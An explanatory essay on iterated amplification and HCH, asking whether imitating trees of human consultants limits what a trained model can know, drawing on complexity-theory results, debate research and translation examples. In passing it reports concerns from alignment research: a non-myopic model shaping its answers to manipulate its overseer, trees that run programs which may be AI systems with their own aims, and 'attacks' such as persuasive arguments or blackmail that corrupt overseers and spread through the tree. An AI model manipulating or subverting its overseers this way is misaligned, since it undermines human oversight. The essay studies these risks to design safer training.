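# Does imitating HCH limit what a model trained by iterated amplification can know?

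## Iterated amplification, HCH and the argument for a ceiling

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train an AI system on tasks too hard for any one person to perform or judge. A person answers a difficult question with help from the current version of the system, the system learns to give the same answer unaided, and the improved system then becomes the helper for harder questions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in a series of essays. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned it into a working training procedure at the AI company OpenAI, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

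With perfect training, the system answers as an endless tree of people would, where each person can put questions to further copies of the tree. Christiano calls this tree HCH. It is an appealing target because it consists only of people thinking and writing to one another, but this may also limit it. An experienced doctor can sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can name a symptom. If no exchange of written questions and answers reproduces that sense, HCH lacks it, and a system that copies HCH would seem bound to lack it too. Whether this limit is real, and whether a different training signal would remove it, are long-running questions about the method.

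### Supervising work that nobody can check

A model here is a neural network that takes in a question and returns an answer. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to fit a training signal. In Go, a short program can supply this signal by determining who won, and people can supply it for labelling photographs. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No person can do these tasks alone, or take in enough of the material to tell whether somebody else did them well. Waiting for results helps little, because they can take years to arrive. Someone learning to compare two designs for a city's transit system by watching how such systems turn out would wait ten years for a new data point.

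The usual workaround is to train on a measurable proxy for the real goal. Reported user satisfaction, for example, partly correlates with long-term benefit to society. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system that optimises hard for the proxy may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification builds the missing signal out of easier ones. A human, H, answers a question with access to a model, M. For example, H judges the two transit designs by asking M what each would cost, which groups of riders each would serve badly and what could go wrong, and then weighing the replies. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this arrangement the amplification of M, written Amp(M). In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H asks a fixed number of subquestions one after another, sees M's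 reply to each, and then gives a final answer.

The other half of the cycle is distillation. M trains on the questions and answers that Amp(M) has produced until it can directly give answers that H needed several calls to M to work out. H then consults the better M, which improves Amp(M) and gives M a new target to match. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification because M copies the answers of Amp(M). An alternative version rewards M for answers that Amp(M) approves of. H doesn't have to be a person at every step. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and used it to generate most of the training data. In their first experiments, they replaced the person with a short program.

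At the start M answers at random, so H gains nothing by asking it. But H can answer some questions alone, and M learns those. With M's help, H can then answer questions that are one step harder. OpenAI's plain-language account describes the same process, in which people break slightly larger tasks into small pieces that the system from the previous step can already solve, and the results become the training signal for the next level. The gain at each level can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of M working together do ten per cent better than a single copy, M still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, rather than side by side as the members of a human team usually do.

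### How perfect imitation leads to HCH

Training of this kind works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far M's answers fall from those of Amp(M). Suppose that the loss reaches zero on every possible question q. Then, for every q,

M(q) = Amp(M)(q).

The right-hand side stands for H's answer to q after H has put some subquestions to M. The equation covers those subquestions as well. M's reply to each of them equals the reply that H would give with M at hand, so one may strike out each call to M and write in another copy of H, who makes further calls to M. Repeating the substitution gives

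M = Amp(M) = Amp(Amp(M)) = Amp(Amp(Amp(M))) = …

After n substitutions there is a tree of people n levels deep, with M left only at the tips. If, for a given question, every branch sooner or later reaches a person who can answer without asking anything further, then M disappears from the tree entirely, and M(q) is whatever those people jointly answer. (An H who would answer the same question differently on different days makes no trouble for the derivation. The equation then holds between the probabilities of each answer.)

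Christiano defined the same object directly. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". When the essay first appeared, in January 2016, Christiano offered HCH as the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems. In a comment on the essay, Rafael Harth observes that HCH is a family of schemes that vary in which person is used and how long that person gets to think. Harth adds that time spent waiting for a reply must not count toward the time limit.

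The step from zero loss to HCH rests on assumptions that no training run can meet. Hubinger lists them as infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The data matter because zero loss on the training questions does not constrain M's answers to other questions, and a wrong answer to an unpractised subquestion spoils every answer that depends on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to cover the subquestions H will ask as well as the questions people care about. Size matters because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of work per answer, while the tree has no such bound.

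An actual run could aim at a more modest target. For a particular prediction algorithm P, paulfchristiano defines a version of HCH as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same version. By construction, it can be no more capable than P. In 2016 he guessed that it would probably be less capable than P, although he thought a version based on maximising a person's evaluation might match its underlying learner. So when the name HCH was introduced, the scheme's inventor already suspected that imitation sacrifices some capability.

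### Adding eight numbers

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose H can add two numbers but do no other arithmetic, and every question is a list of numbers to sum. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is too long for H to sum alone.

In the first round, H adds lists of two numbers without M's help, and M learns to do the same. In the second round, the lists have four numbers. H sends each half to M and adds the two replies, and M learns to sum four numbers directly. In the third round, H receives the list of eight. M returns 9 for the first half and 22 for the second, H adds these, and M learns to answer 31.

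| Round | List length M can sum afterwards | H's work on one training question | Additions if people do all the work | M's work after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 addition | 1 | 1 pass |
| 2 | 4 | 1 addition, 2 calls to M | 3 | 1 pass |
| 3 | 8 | 1 addition, 2 calls to M | 7 | 1 pass |

A pass is one run of the network from question to answer. Without a model, a tree of people needs seven additions for the eight numbers: four to add the pairs, two to add the results and one to get the total. After n rounds the list can have 2ⁿ numbers, and the tree needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions, while H does at most one addition per training question.

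Both routes give 31. Distillation changes how much computation the answer takes, but not the answer. Perfect imitation also preserves mistakes. If H always takes 5 + 9 to be 13, the tree returns 30, and so does a model that imitates it perfectly.

Christiano and colleagues included a task of this kind in their experiments. A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the task is to add up its values over all strings that fit a pattern with some digits left open. A pattern with three open digits, for example, fits eight strings, so the answer is the sum of eight values. H fills the first open digit with a 0, then with a 1, asks M for the two smaller sums and adds them. After training, M doesn't have to follow this procedure. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artefact of training that the method discards, and they expect the trained model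 to reach its answers by other means.

Richard_Kennaway, another commenter under paulfchristiano's essay, doubted that this gains much. If Hugh passes on only smaller questions and does the rest himself, he argued, the machine gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. He is right for eight numbers, but the objection weakens as the tree grows. Forty rounds would take the list to about 1.1 trillion numbers, and a person adding one pair a second would need about 35,000 years to finish. (H never has to read the whole list, as long as he can refer to its halves.) An ideal model would return a sum that no person could have worked out, although no step in its training went beyond adding two numbers. If imitating HCH does impose a limit, that limit can be far above what one person could do in a lifetime.

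### Why the equation needs a base case

The equation M = Amp(M) requires only that M and Amp(M) agree, and some choices of H make this trivial. Suppose that H forwards every question to M unchanged and reports M's answer. Amp(M) is then identical to M, whatever M is. A model that answers "seven" to every question has zero loss, and so does a model that is always correct. A fixed point of an operation is anything the operation leaves unchanged, so with this H every possible model is a fixed point of amplification. Vaniver, also commenting on the essay, describes the result as an infinite tower that never does any work.

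An H can appear to do useful work and still have the same problem. Suppose that H, when asked for x + y, asks M for x + (y + 1) and subtracts one from the reply. Each step is sound arithmetic, yet a model that always overshoots by five passes the test. It answers the subquestion with x + y + 6, and H subtracts one to get x + y + 5, which is exactly what the model would have said to the original question. A model that overshoots by any other fixed amount would pass too. Suppose instead that x and y are whole numbers from zero upwards, and that H asks for x + (y − 1) and adds one, unless y is zero, in which case H answers x without help. Then only the true sum passes, because every chain of questions ends in one that H answers alone.

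The commenter cousin_it raised the problem with a more harmful example. HCH might contain a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, and such a tree would be self-consistent. paulfchristiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition, even for a known H, unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that no chain of queries goes on forever. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not rely on a training method to find the good one by itself.

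Training in rounds from a base case partly achieves this. The process starts with an arbitrary model M₀, and each new model copies the amplified version of the last, so M₁ = Amp(M₀), M₂ = Amp(M₁) and so on. After n rounds, the model answers as HCH does on every question whose tree is at most n levels deep, and M₀'s arbitrary guesses no longer affect those answers. With the forwarding H, however, M₀'s guesses remain after every round. Harth sketches a similar sequence for a real prediction algorithm. It starts from a prediction of the person's own output, each later stage learns from the one before, and the intended system is a limit that no finite number of training runs reaches.

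All this depends on how H handles questions. Vaniver suggests that H answer whatever he can and split whatever he can't, attaching to each subquestion a count of how finely he and his copies have already divided the problem, or even the full chain of questions so far. A copy can then notice circular reasoning, such as A depending on B, B on C and C on A, and can report when it is making no progress.

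*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research non-profit Ought, uses f(x, n) to denote a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to a human worker, who has 15 minutes for each short task. When H asks a subquestion, H also decides what share of the remaining budget it may use, and the calls it actually uses are deducted from the parent's budget. Forwarding a question is then pointless, because the budget eventually runs out and the last worker has to answer alone. Ought identifies HCH with the limit in which n is unbounded. For imitative amplification, one can make the budget part of the question. Each subquestion then has a smaller budget than its parent, so the chain must end and the equation has a single solution.

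Neither device ensures that the solution is a good one, since an H who is poor at dividing up problems produces a well-defined tree with poor answers. The model can also influence H through its answers. Hubinger notes that a model which chose its answers for their consequences might make them simpler, and so less useful, to make H easier to predict. He would like to verify that a model is "myopic", meaning that it settles each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH. The derivation of HCH assumes that the model is myopic.

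### The argument in four premises

The ceiling of a training target is the best that the target can teach a model that learns it completely. It matters whether the ceiling is supposed to limit the model's answers, its speed, or the knowledge stored in its weights. In the addition example, the tree determines the model's answers, but the model can be faster than the tree. The following argument, that intuition cannot get through, is mainly about answers.

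1. A model that imitates Amp(M) perfectly gives the answers of HCH.
2. HCH can answer only what human steps, joined by messages, can produce within the budget.
3. Some intuitions lie outside anything that such steps and messages can produce.
4. The model gets knowledge from nothing but the answers it imitates.

Therefore those intuitions never reach the model.

The first premise is a mathematical result if data, model size and training time are unlimited and H's questions eventually end. How the premise applies to real models, which imitate imperfectly, is still an open question.

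The claim about human steps and messages nearly restates the definition of HCH, and it doesn't rule out intuition within a step, where H may use everything in H's head, including hunches. If H is an experienced doctor and one step is enough for her to look over the patient's records, her sense that something is wrong shapes her answer, and M learns to give that answer even though neither could explain it. The tree loses only what one person would need to pass to another but cannot write down. Arithmetic loses nothing in this way. In Ought's worked example, 351 × 5019, one of the subquestions might be 300 × 5019, and whoever receives the product needs no feel for how somebody else arrived at it. Other tasks do lose something, and Ought faces this problem in practice. Real workers cannot freeze while they wait for replies, so Ought leans towards having a fresh worker take over after each reply.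 This destroys any state of mind the earlier worker had built up, a loss Ought judges probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes for their successors. Much of the dispute over intuition is about whether notes are an adequate substitute.

The size of a step and the size of the budget therefore both matter. A doctor with 15 minutes and one page of the record is a different H from a doctor with a day and the whole file, and a tree built from the first may fail where a tree built from the second succeeds. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that problems require, bears on the separate question of how much explicit computation a tree can carry out under a given budget.

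The premise with the least settled support is that some intuitions lie beyond the tree. Hubinger says that if trees of people cannot replicate "intuitive flashes of insight", and the work that people want from advanced AI needs such flashes, then imitative amplification will not be good enough at that work. He also says that if a person can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones, the method should do well. This has to be true only of the people who supply the training data, who may have had a good deal of practice at it. Christiano and colleagues think it likely that people can divide up realistic tasks, and they point to human organisations, which often outperform any individual, but they leave a convincing demonstration to future work. The success of organisations shows that coordination helps, but not that enough coordination would supply every insight a problem might require.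 Amplification can improve on M round after round and still level off below some of what people, or other learning systems, are able to know.

Vaniver defends HCH with an example in which Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C. He asks for a proof of each. The copy who receives A sees that three smaller lemmas would prove it, and so on down the tree, until the proofs are passed back up. Most of this work is explicit and easy to pass between copies. But Hugh sees all at once that A, B and C would be enough, and on hard problems that may be the flash of insight. The tree has this insight if some copy of Hugh can have it within one step. Otherwise, the tree must reach the proof another way, such as by trying a great many candidate lemmas, and whether that is feasible depends on the budget.

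The last premise accurately describes the pure form of the scheme. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improves by a similar alternation, in which a network learns from the results of a search that uses the network. But the rules of the game determine who won, so the program can discover moves that no person taught it. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between their method and methods of this kind is that theirs has no such external objective. In iterated amplification, how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies implicitly defines what counts as a good answer. A scheme departs from the premise if it adds a second source of knowledge, such as a measured outcome or text from which M learned beforehand.

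At zero loss, the other three premises are enough to put a ceiling on the model's answers. If every answer matches HCH's, the model gives no answer that HCH could not give, wherever it got its knowledge and whatever else its weights contain. The restriction on sources matters when the claim is about what the weights contain, or about a model that imitates HCH imperfectly. Hubinger has questioned the restriction in these cases. He remarks that a model could become stronger than the targets it learned to imitate if it significantly compresses what they do, and he considers such compression necessary to keep the cost of training competitive. A model that has found a shorter way to compute the tree's answers may hold something in its weights that no one in the tree knows. With perfect imitation, this would never show in an answer. But every real model imitates imperfectly, and where its answers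 differ from the tree's, they can be better as well as worse.

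## What HCH can compute in principle and on a budget

The second premise limits HCH to what people and their messages can produce within the budget, and complexity theory shows fairly exactly how much this excludes. With an unlimited budget, HCH can work out almost anything a computer could, including intuitions, provided that the people in the tree may carry out procedures they don't understand. It can work out far less on any realistic budget.

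### Replacing the person with a program

Nobody can describe a person precisely enough to prove theorems about what people can do with unlimited help, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replaced the person with a program in *AI safety via debate*. They studied debate, a related training method in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. They let the judge be any program H that runs in polynomial time, gave the models unlimited computing power, and asked which problems this setup would solve if both models played perfectly. Since only the judge's computing power is limited, the result shows how much debate can add to what a weak supervisor could do alone.

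A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³. The yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve form the class P, which theorists use as a rough stand-in for what computers can do at scale. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. EXP allows exponential time, up to 2 raised to some power of n. R contains every decidable problem, meaning every problem for which some program always stops with the right answer, however much time and memory it needs. Each of these classes contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P, but not that PSPACE differs from either. Some problems lie outside even R, such as telling whether an arbitrary program will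 ever stop.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applies the same method to amplification. A training scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which any perfectly trained model solves that problem. H may consult the model, and only the time H spends writing the question and reading the reply counts toward H's time limit. That limit is a power of the length of the original question. If it depended on the length of each subquestion instead, messages could get longer at every level of the tree and the limit would restrict H very little. H's strategy can differ from problem to problem, so the definition in effect assumes that H already has the right method for each one.

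### A formula with three variables

The simplest route to PSPACE uses true-or-false formulas such as this one, where each variable is 0 or 1:

there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z.

H sends out two subquestions, one with x set to 0 and one with x set to 1. Each copy of H that receives one does the same with y, and the next copies do the same with z. Once every variable has a value, a copy of H checks the resulting statement without asking further subquestions. A copy handling a "there is" variable reports true if at least one reply is true, and a copy handling a "for every" variable reports true only if both replies are true.

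Here x = 0 fails, because y = 0 then makes the first part false. But x = 1 works, since z can always take the opposite value to y, so the whole formula is true. The tree has 8 leaves and 15 nodes. With 50 variables it would have about 2.25 quadrillion nodes, and one person handling a node every second would need about 71 million years. But that tree is 51 levels deep, and no message is longer than the formula. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE reduces to formulas of this kind with polynomial length, so HCH with a suitable H can solve all of PSPACE.

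Irving and colleagues used these formulas for debate, with one debater choosing the "there is" values and the other the "for every" values. They note that PSPACE can be described equivalently as adversarial games of polynomial length or as recursion of polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the games and amplification to the recursion. Amplification can also count the primes below a very large number, another of their examples. Much as it added the eight numbers, it halves the range until each part contains a single number that H can test. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the tree is about 100 levels deep.

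### Running a machine through the tree

Hubinger's own proofs have the tree simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. At every step, the machine reads the symbol there, consults a short table of rules, writes a symbol, moves the head at most one cell and updates its internal state. For every ordinary program, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing. The size of the class of problems HCH can solve depends on how the people in the tree pass the machine's record to one another.

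In the first proof, each copy of H receives the machine's full tape, carries out one step, and asks M what the machine will answer from the new position. The next copy of H carries out the next step, and so on until the machine stops and the answer comes back along the chain. The chain may be exponentially long, but each H has only polynomial time to read and copy the tape. The method therefore works only for machines that use polynomial memory, which again gives PSPACE.

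A comment under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sketches a way for HCH to simulate a Turing machine without anyone writing out the tape. Suppose H wants to know what cell 50 held at time 20, and whether the head was there and in what state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 49, 50 and 51 at time 19. H asks copies of itself about those three cells and applies the rule table to their answers. Each copy asks about three cells at time 18, and so on back to time 0, when the tape holds the original input and H can look at it directly. To learn whether the machine accepts, H asks for its state at some time by which it must have stopped. In reply to the comment, Hubinger said he was already preparing a similar proof, and he then raised his result from PSPACE to EXP.

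This reaches EXP because large numbers take few digits to write. A computation may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but about a hundred binary digits are enough to identify any step, and about a hundred more identify any cell it could have visited by then. A question about that cell at that step is therefore short, even though the full record would fill every computer on Earth.

The question about time 20 leads to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) questions about time 0. Nearly all of them are duplicates, since only 441 combinations of cell and time come up anywhere in the tree. Separate people would work out the same cell again each time somebody asked about it. A model that has learned the 441 answers doesn't have to repeat this work, but its training must have covered all of them. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, even the distinct questions would be far too many for any training run to cover.

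So far, the people have exchanged plain text of limited length, which is called weak HCH. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers to stored objects of any size, which the recipient can open a piece at a time and which can contain further pointers. Hubinger adapts the relay to strong HCH by storing the tape as a chain of cells, each with pointers to its neighbours. H changes one cell and passes on a pointer to the next cell, so the tape can be any length. The relay can then run any machine that eventually stops, so strong HCH can solve every problem in R.

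### What the results establish

| Training target | Class in Hubinger's first list | Class after his revision | What H does |
|---|---|---|---|
| H working alone | P | P | Answers without help |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP | Simulates a machine through short messages |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | R | Simulates a machine through pointers |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP | Works out an answer with M's help and scores M's answer by its closeness to it |
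| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP | Rates answers in the same way, to train a model of the ratings |

Hubinger proves lower bounds for the amplification and reward schemes, so each can solve at least the problems in its class and possibly more. For weak HCH, there is also an upper bound. If questions are limited to polynomial length, there are only exponentially many of them. A computer could list them all, fill in the answers H can give alone, then the answers that depend only on those, and so on, finishing in exponential time. So weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP in this model. Strong HCH can't get beyond R as long as H is a program and every chain of questions ends, because a computer could then work through the whole tree.

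The last two rows help answer whether training on reward instead of imitation would change the limit. In recursive reward modelling, people helped by earlier models rate a new model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the new model trains to earn high predicted ratings. Earlier work had put this scheme only at NP, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check. In Hubinger's proofs for both reward schemes, H gives the highest score to the answer H would have given with M's help, so pursuing reward amounts to imitation and reaches at least as far.

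Approval-based amplification without pointers has the same limit when the tree can be of any depth. The table-filling argument still applies, because trying every possible answer to each question only multiplies the work by another exponential. The two signals differ in power when the tree is shallow. Imitating an unaided H gives P, while rewarding answers that an unaided H can check gives NP. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the judge can compare any two holiday destinations. To find the best of a thousand, imitative amplification needs a knockout tournament ten rounds deep. A debate needs only two statements, because a debater who names anything short of the best loses to an opponent who names something better.

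### How the budget sets the ceiling

The proofs let the tree use as many people as it likes. Putting limits back changes the class at once, even though H's own time limit stays the same throughout:

| Limit on the tree | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| A polynomial number of human steps in total | P |
| Polynomial depth, any number of people | PSPACE |
| Any depth, messages of polynomial length | EXP |
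| Any depth, messages with pointers | R |

The first row holds because a single computer could run every copy of H in turn and still finish in polynomial time. The second holds because one worker could explore the tree one branch at a time, remembering only the path back to the top. Ought's f(x, n), which allows at most n calls to a human worker, belongs in the first row whenever n is at most polynomial in the question's length. With that budget, the tree may do much more than one person can, but it doesn't gain the power described in the lower rows.

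If HCH's budget is unlimited, the third premise of the argument fails for any intuition that a program could reproduce. For example, the doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill may be relying only on things that fit into a question, such as the patient's records and a recording of his voice. If so, and if some program gives the same verdicts, the people in HCH can execute that program by hand without knowing any medicine, or even that the numbers concern a patient.

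The number of worker calls HCH needs depends on the program it runs. Suppose a neural network with a billion weights is enough to reach a verdict on a patient. One pass through a simple network of that size takes about a billion multiplications and as many additions. A worker who has 15 minutes and manages one operation a second completes 900, so a single verdict would take about 2.2 million worker calls, not counting the effort of passing numbers around. That is absurd for one patient but far from impossible, whereas a program that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would never be feasible. For the billion-weight network, distillation might also reduce the work to a single pass through the trained model.

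Somebody must also have the program. In the proofs, the theorist picks H to suit the problem, which hides this difficulty completely. One comment on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes constant time for a program with the proof written into it. That is no help to anyone who lacks the proof. The same comment imagines an AI system that estimates the efficiency of wind turbines by inventing a clever new algorithm. The task was in P all along, but no person had found the way to do it. An unlimited tree could try every program in order of length, but it would need some way to recognise a good one. (Whether a tree can come to know everything that some other computation knows is a separate condition, which Christiano calls ascription universality.)

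Human time can accomplish more if the tree doesn't have to do all the work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read to settle a debate correctly. When the debate is about a circuit, a computation built from simple logical gates, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's index, its claimed output and its two inputs. With s gates this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The researchers also prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

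Imitative amplification has no opponent who finds the faulty gate, so every gate that matters has to come out right. The 23-bit figure, though, assumes debaters with unlimited power and an honest debater who never misses an error. In a comment, Irving describes both methods as faster ways to evaluate an enormous computation than following every branch. He adds that someone still has to ask whether slightly altered versions of that full computation are safe. They may not be if people are systematically biased, and reaching the same result faster won't fix that.

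### Programs that nobody in the tree understands

In all of Hubinger's proofs for HCH, the people in the tree execute a machine step by step without having to know what it does, so the tree works more like a computer than like a group of people thinking together. The tree returns the machine's answer, even if the machine is an AI system with aims of its own.

Hubinger also argues that HCH is only a group of people, and that there is a strong case it would be aligned, in the sense of at least trying to do what its users want, if one can instruct those people not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines. But that instruction forbids the strategies his theorems use to reach EXP and R, so the theorems don't show what HCH could compute while following it.

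The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that alignment is then trivial. One could instruct the people to answer only simple arithmetic questions, and the tree would be perfectly safe and nearly useless. Calling HCH aligned is therefore meaningful only if one also says how competent it is supposed to be. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view to say that real people with careful instructions are more likely to form a tree that can't compete with other AI systems than one that is unaligned. William Saunders, another researcher working on amplification, suspected that the right restrictions would be hard to find, because they would have to rule out dangerous searches and programs while leaving the system highly capable. Finding them could take a good deal of further alignment work.

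In some versions of the scheme discussed in the exchange, each person sees only a very small piece of the task. It is hard to see how such a tree could do anything complex except by executing programs. Hubinger shares this doubt and thinks each person needs to see much more of the task.

The tree should probably be allowed to use a procedure if anyone in it has good reason to trust that procedure. Requiring full understanding would be too strict, since most people who do long division couldn't prove that it works, yet they have good reason to trust it. A network that detects illness from medical records in a way nobody can explain is much more doubtful, although the tree could spend part of its budget testing it on old cases. If the instructions exclude the network, the 2.2 million calls no longer matter and the doctor's intuition is out of reach again. A larger budget wouldn't help, because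 the limit comes from a safety rule.

### Real people and polynomial-time programs

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. Complexity classes also match human abilities only loosely. One commenter on Hubinger's post observes that a person can solve any small logic puzzle of a type that is probably outside P in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed grows as questions get longer, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention for any question. Another comment calls the Turing machine proofs less persuasive than the original one for debate, because a real tree wouldn't work by simulating machines, whereas a real debate might well work by narrowing down a disagreement.

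The results may also be a problem for safety arguments that assume perfect training. A perfectly trained model in these schemes would solve problems far outside P, which no machine that people could build can solve at any useful size. A commenter concluded that nobody will ever build such a model, so these arguments don't cover the systems people will actually get. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over to real models, and said the schemes need guarantees that hold even when training is imperfect. He didn't think this counted against the schemes themselves.

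Later work on debate models the person in a way that suits intuition better. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Nobody can execute the judgement by hand in this model, because nobody has its program. A Turing machine stands for a plan written in ordinary language, each query to the oracle is one act of human judgement, and the aim is to solve hard problems with few queries. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same set-up.

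The formula proof still works with an oracle at the leaves, so a tree can apply one person's unexplained judgement to exponentially many separate cases and combine the verdicts. The doctor could, in effect, look at every patient in the country. But if the answer depends on seeing a whole that is too large for any one person's step, the oracle can only give verdicts on the parts, however many queries the tree makes. People may or may not be able to combine those verdicts by rule, and no theorem about polynomial-time programs settles whether they can.

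Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own judge. When an argument uses a concept mechanically, a judge who doesn't understand the concept can still check that each step follows the rules. But they note that people routinely reason about complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise, and they are unsure whether the theoretical result holds for that kind of reasoning. They suggest testing this with debates between people, in fields where the debaters have expertise that the judge lacks.

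## Skills that people have but cannot break into subquestions

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot state. The doctor's sense that a patient is seriously ill is an example, and so is fluency in a language. Someone fluent in French can tell at once what a sentence means and how an English speaker would say it, usually without being able to give a rule for either judgement. The argument's third premise is that human steps and messages cannot produce some intuitions. For intuitions that H already has, whether this is true depends mostly on how much of the task H sees at once.

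### When one person sees the whole task

Suppose H is a professional translator, each question is a paragraph of French, and H has 15 minutes to answer it. H translates the paragraph into English without asking M anything. M then trains on the French paragraphs paired with H's translations. At zero loss, M translates every paragraph as H would, including the wording choices that H could not justify.

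Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes how a person acquires a skill like this. The person learns a model of f from many examples of a phrase x with its translation f(x), but may only be able to inspect that model by running it on a new phrase. Distillation requires only that H can run f. H translates whatever paragraphs the trainers supply, and M learns from the resulting pairs, much as H once did. As with the doctor who can look over a patient's records in one step, the skill is part of HCH from the start, so the third premise is false for any skill that fits into a single step.

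H's intuition also affects what M learns when H does ask subquestions. A person comparing two transit designs may have a hunch that night-shift workers will fare badly under one of them, and ask about that first. The hunch affects the final answer, which M learns to give.

Longer tasks are harder. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, so it takes 27 people just to read a novel of 100,000 words. Each of them may translate their part well, but the narrator has to sound like the same person throughout. The translators can share notes on how to spell the names and which characters are on formal terms, but it is much harder to write down how a narrator sounds. A translator would get a feel for this by reading the whole book, which no one in the tree has done.

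### When the task arrives in pieces

The sentence *Elle s'est regardée dans la glace* means "She looked at herself in the mirror". The noun *glace* can also mean ice or ice cream, though a French speaker reading the sentence would hardly notice the ambiguity. If one worker receives only *elle s'est regardée* and another only *dans la glace*, the first correctly returns "she looked at herself", but the second returns "in the ice". The second worker may know French perfectly well, but she would have needed to see the whole sentence to recognize that *glace* meant "mirror".

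In this case the tree can fix the problem. The second worker lists all three meanings, and another worker answers a short question about whether people look at themselves in ice, ice cream or mirrors. This works because someone can say what the choice depends on.

People cannot always break a skill into subquestions. Suppose a character in a story says *Bravo*. If the character is sincere, "Well done" is a good translation, but if the character is sarcastic, the meaning is closer to "Now look what you've done". A translator who has read the scene can usually tell which it is. In an HCH tree where each person sees only a fragment of the scene, people must ask whether something has just gone wrong, whether the speaker is angry, whether this character tends to be sarcastic, and about any other cues they have thought to list. If the translator relies on a cue she has never noticed using, nobody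 asks about it. HCH then mistranslates some of these scenes, and a model that imitates it perfectly does too, even if the same network could have learned to translate them correctly from H's own translations.

A bigger tree doesn't solve this by itself. Its workers could run a good translation program by hand, but they would first need one. French consists of facts about how people happen to use words, and the workers can't derive those facts by calculation alone. They also couldn't tell a good program from a bad one without reading whole sentences. The tree can still collect a great deal of French from small questions, such as what words and common phrases mean, but it loses whatever H knows only when looking at longer text.

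### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

A translator can read *Elle s'est regardée dans la glace* in about two seconds, so the reason for cutting it up is safety. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) distinguishes two versions of H, whom he calls the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task, and may look at as much of the input and of the replies to subquestions as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. They pass anything larger to other copies without looking at it, much as people in strong HCH pass on pointers. Saunders had mostly pictured the high-bandwidth version when thinking about Christiano's scheme, but concluded from later essays and discussions that Christiano intended the low-bandwidth one.

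Christiano worried about attacks, his term for messages that cause a normally cooperative person to stop cooperating. If a person misbehaves at random on one day in a million, a group can protect itself by having several copies of that person check one another. This doesn't work against a clever argument for sabotaging the group, because ten copies who read the same argument will all be persuaded by it. Saunders gives blackmail as another example of an attack, along with the human equivalent of an adversarial example (an input designed to make a model fail). One corrupted person could put the attack into messages to others and spread it through the tree.

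Christiano hoped that sufficiently simple questions contain no attacks. To make this precise, he imagines a person picking questions at random by a mixture of strategies, none of them actively evil. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10⁸), and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ draws has about 100. If people can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, nobody in the group ever reads an attack. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

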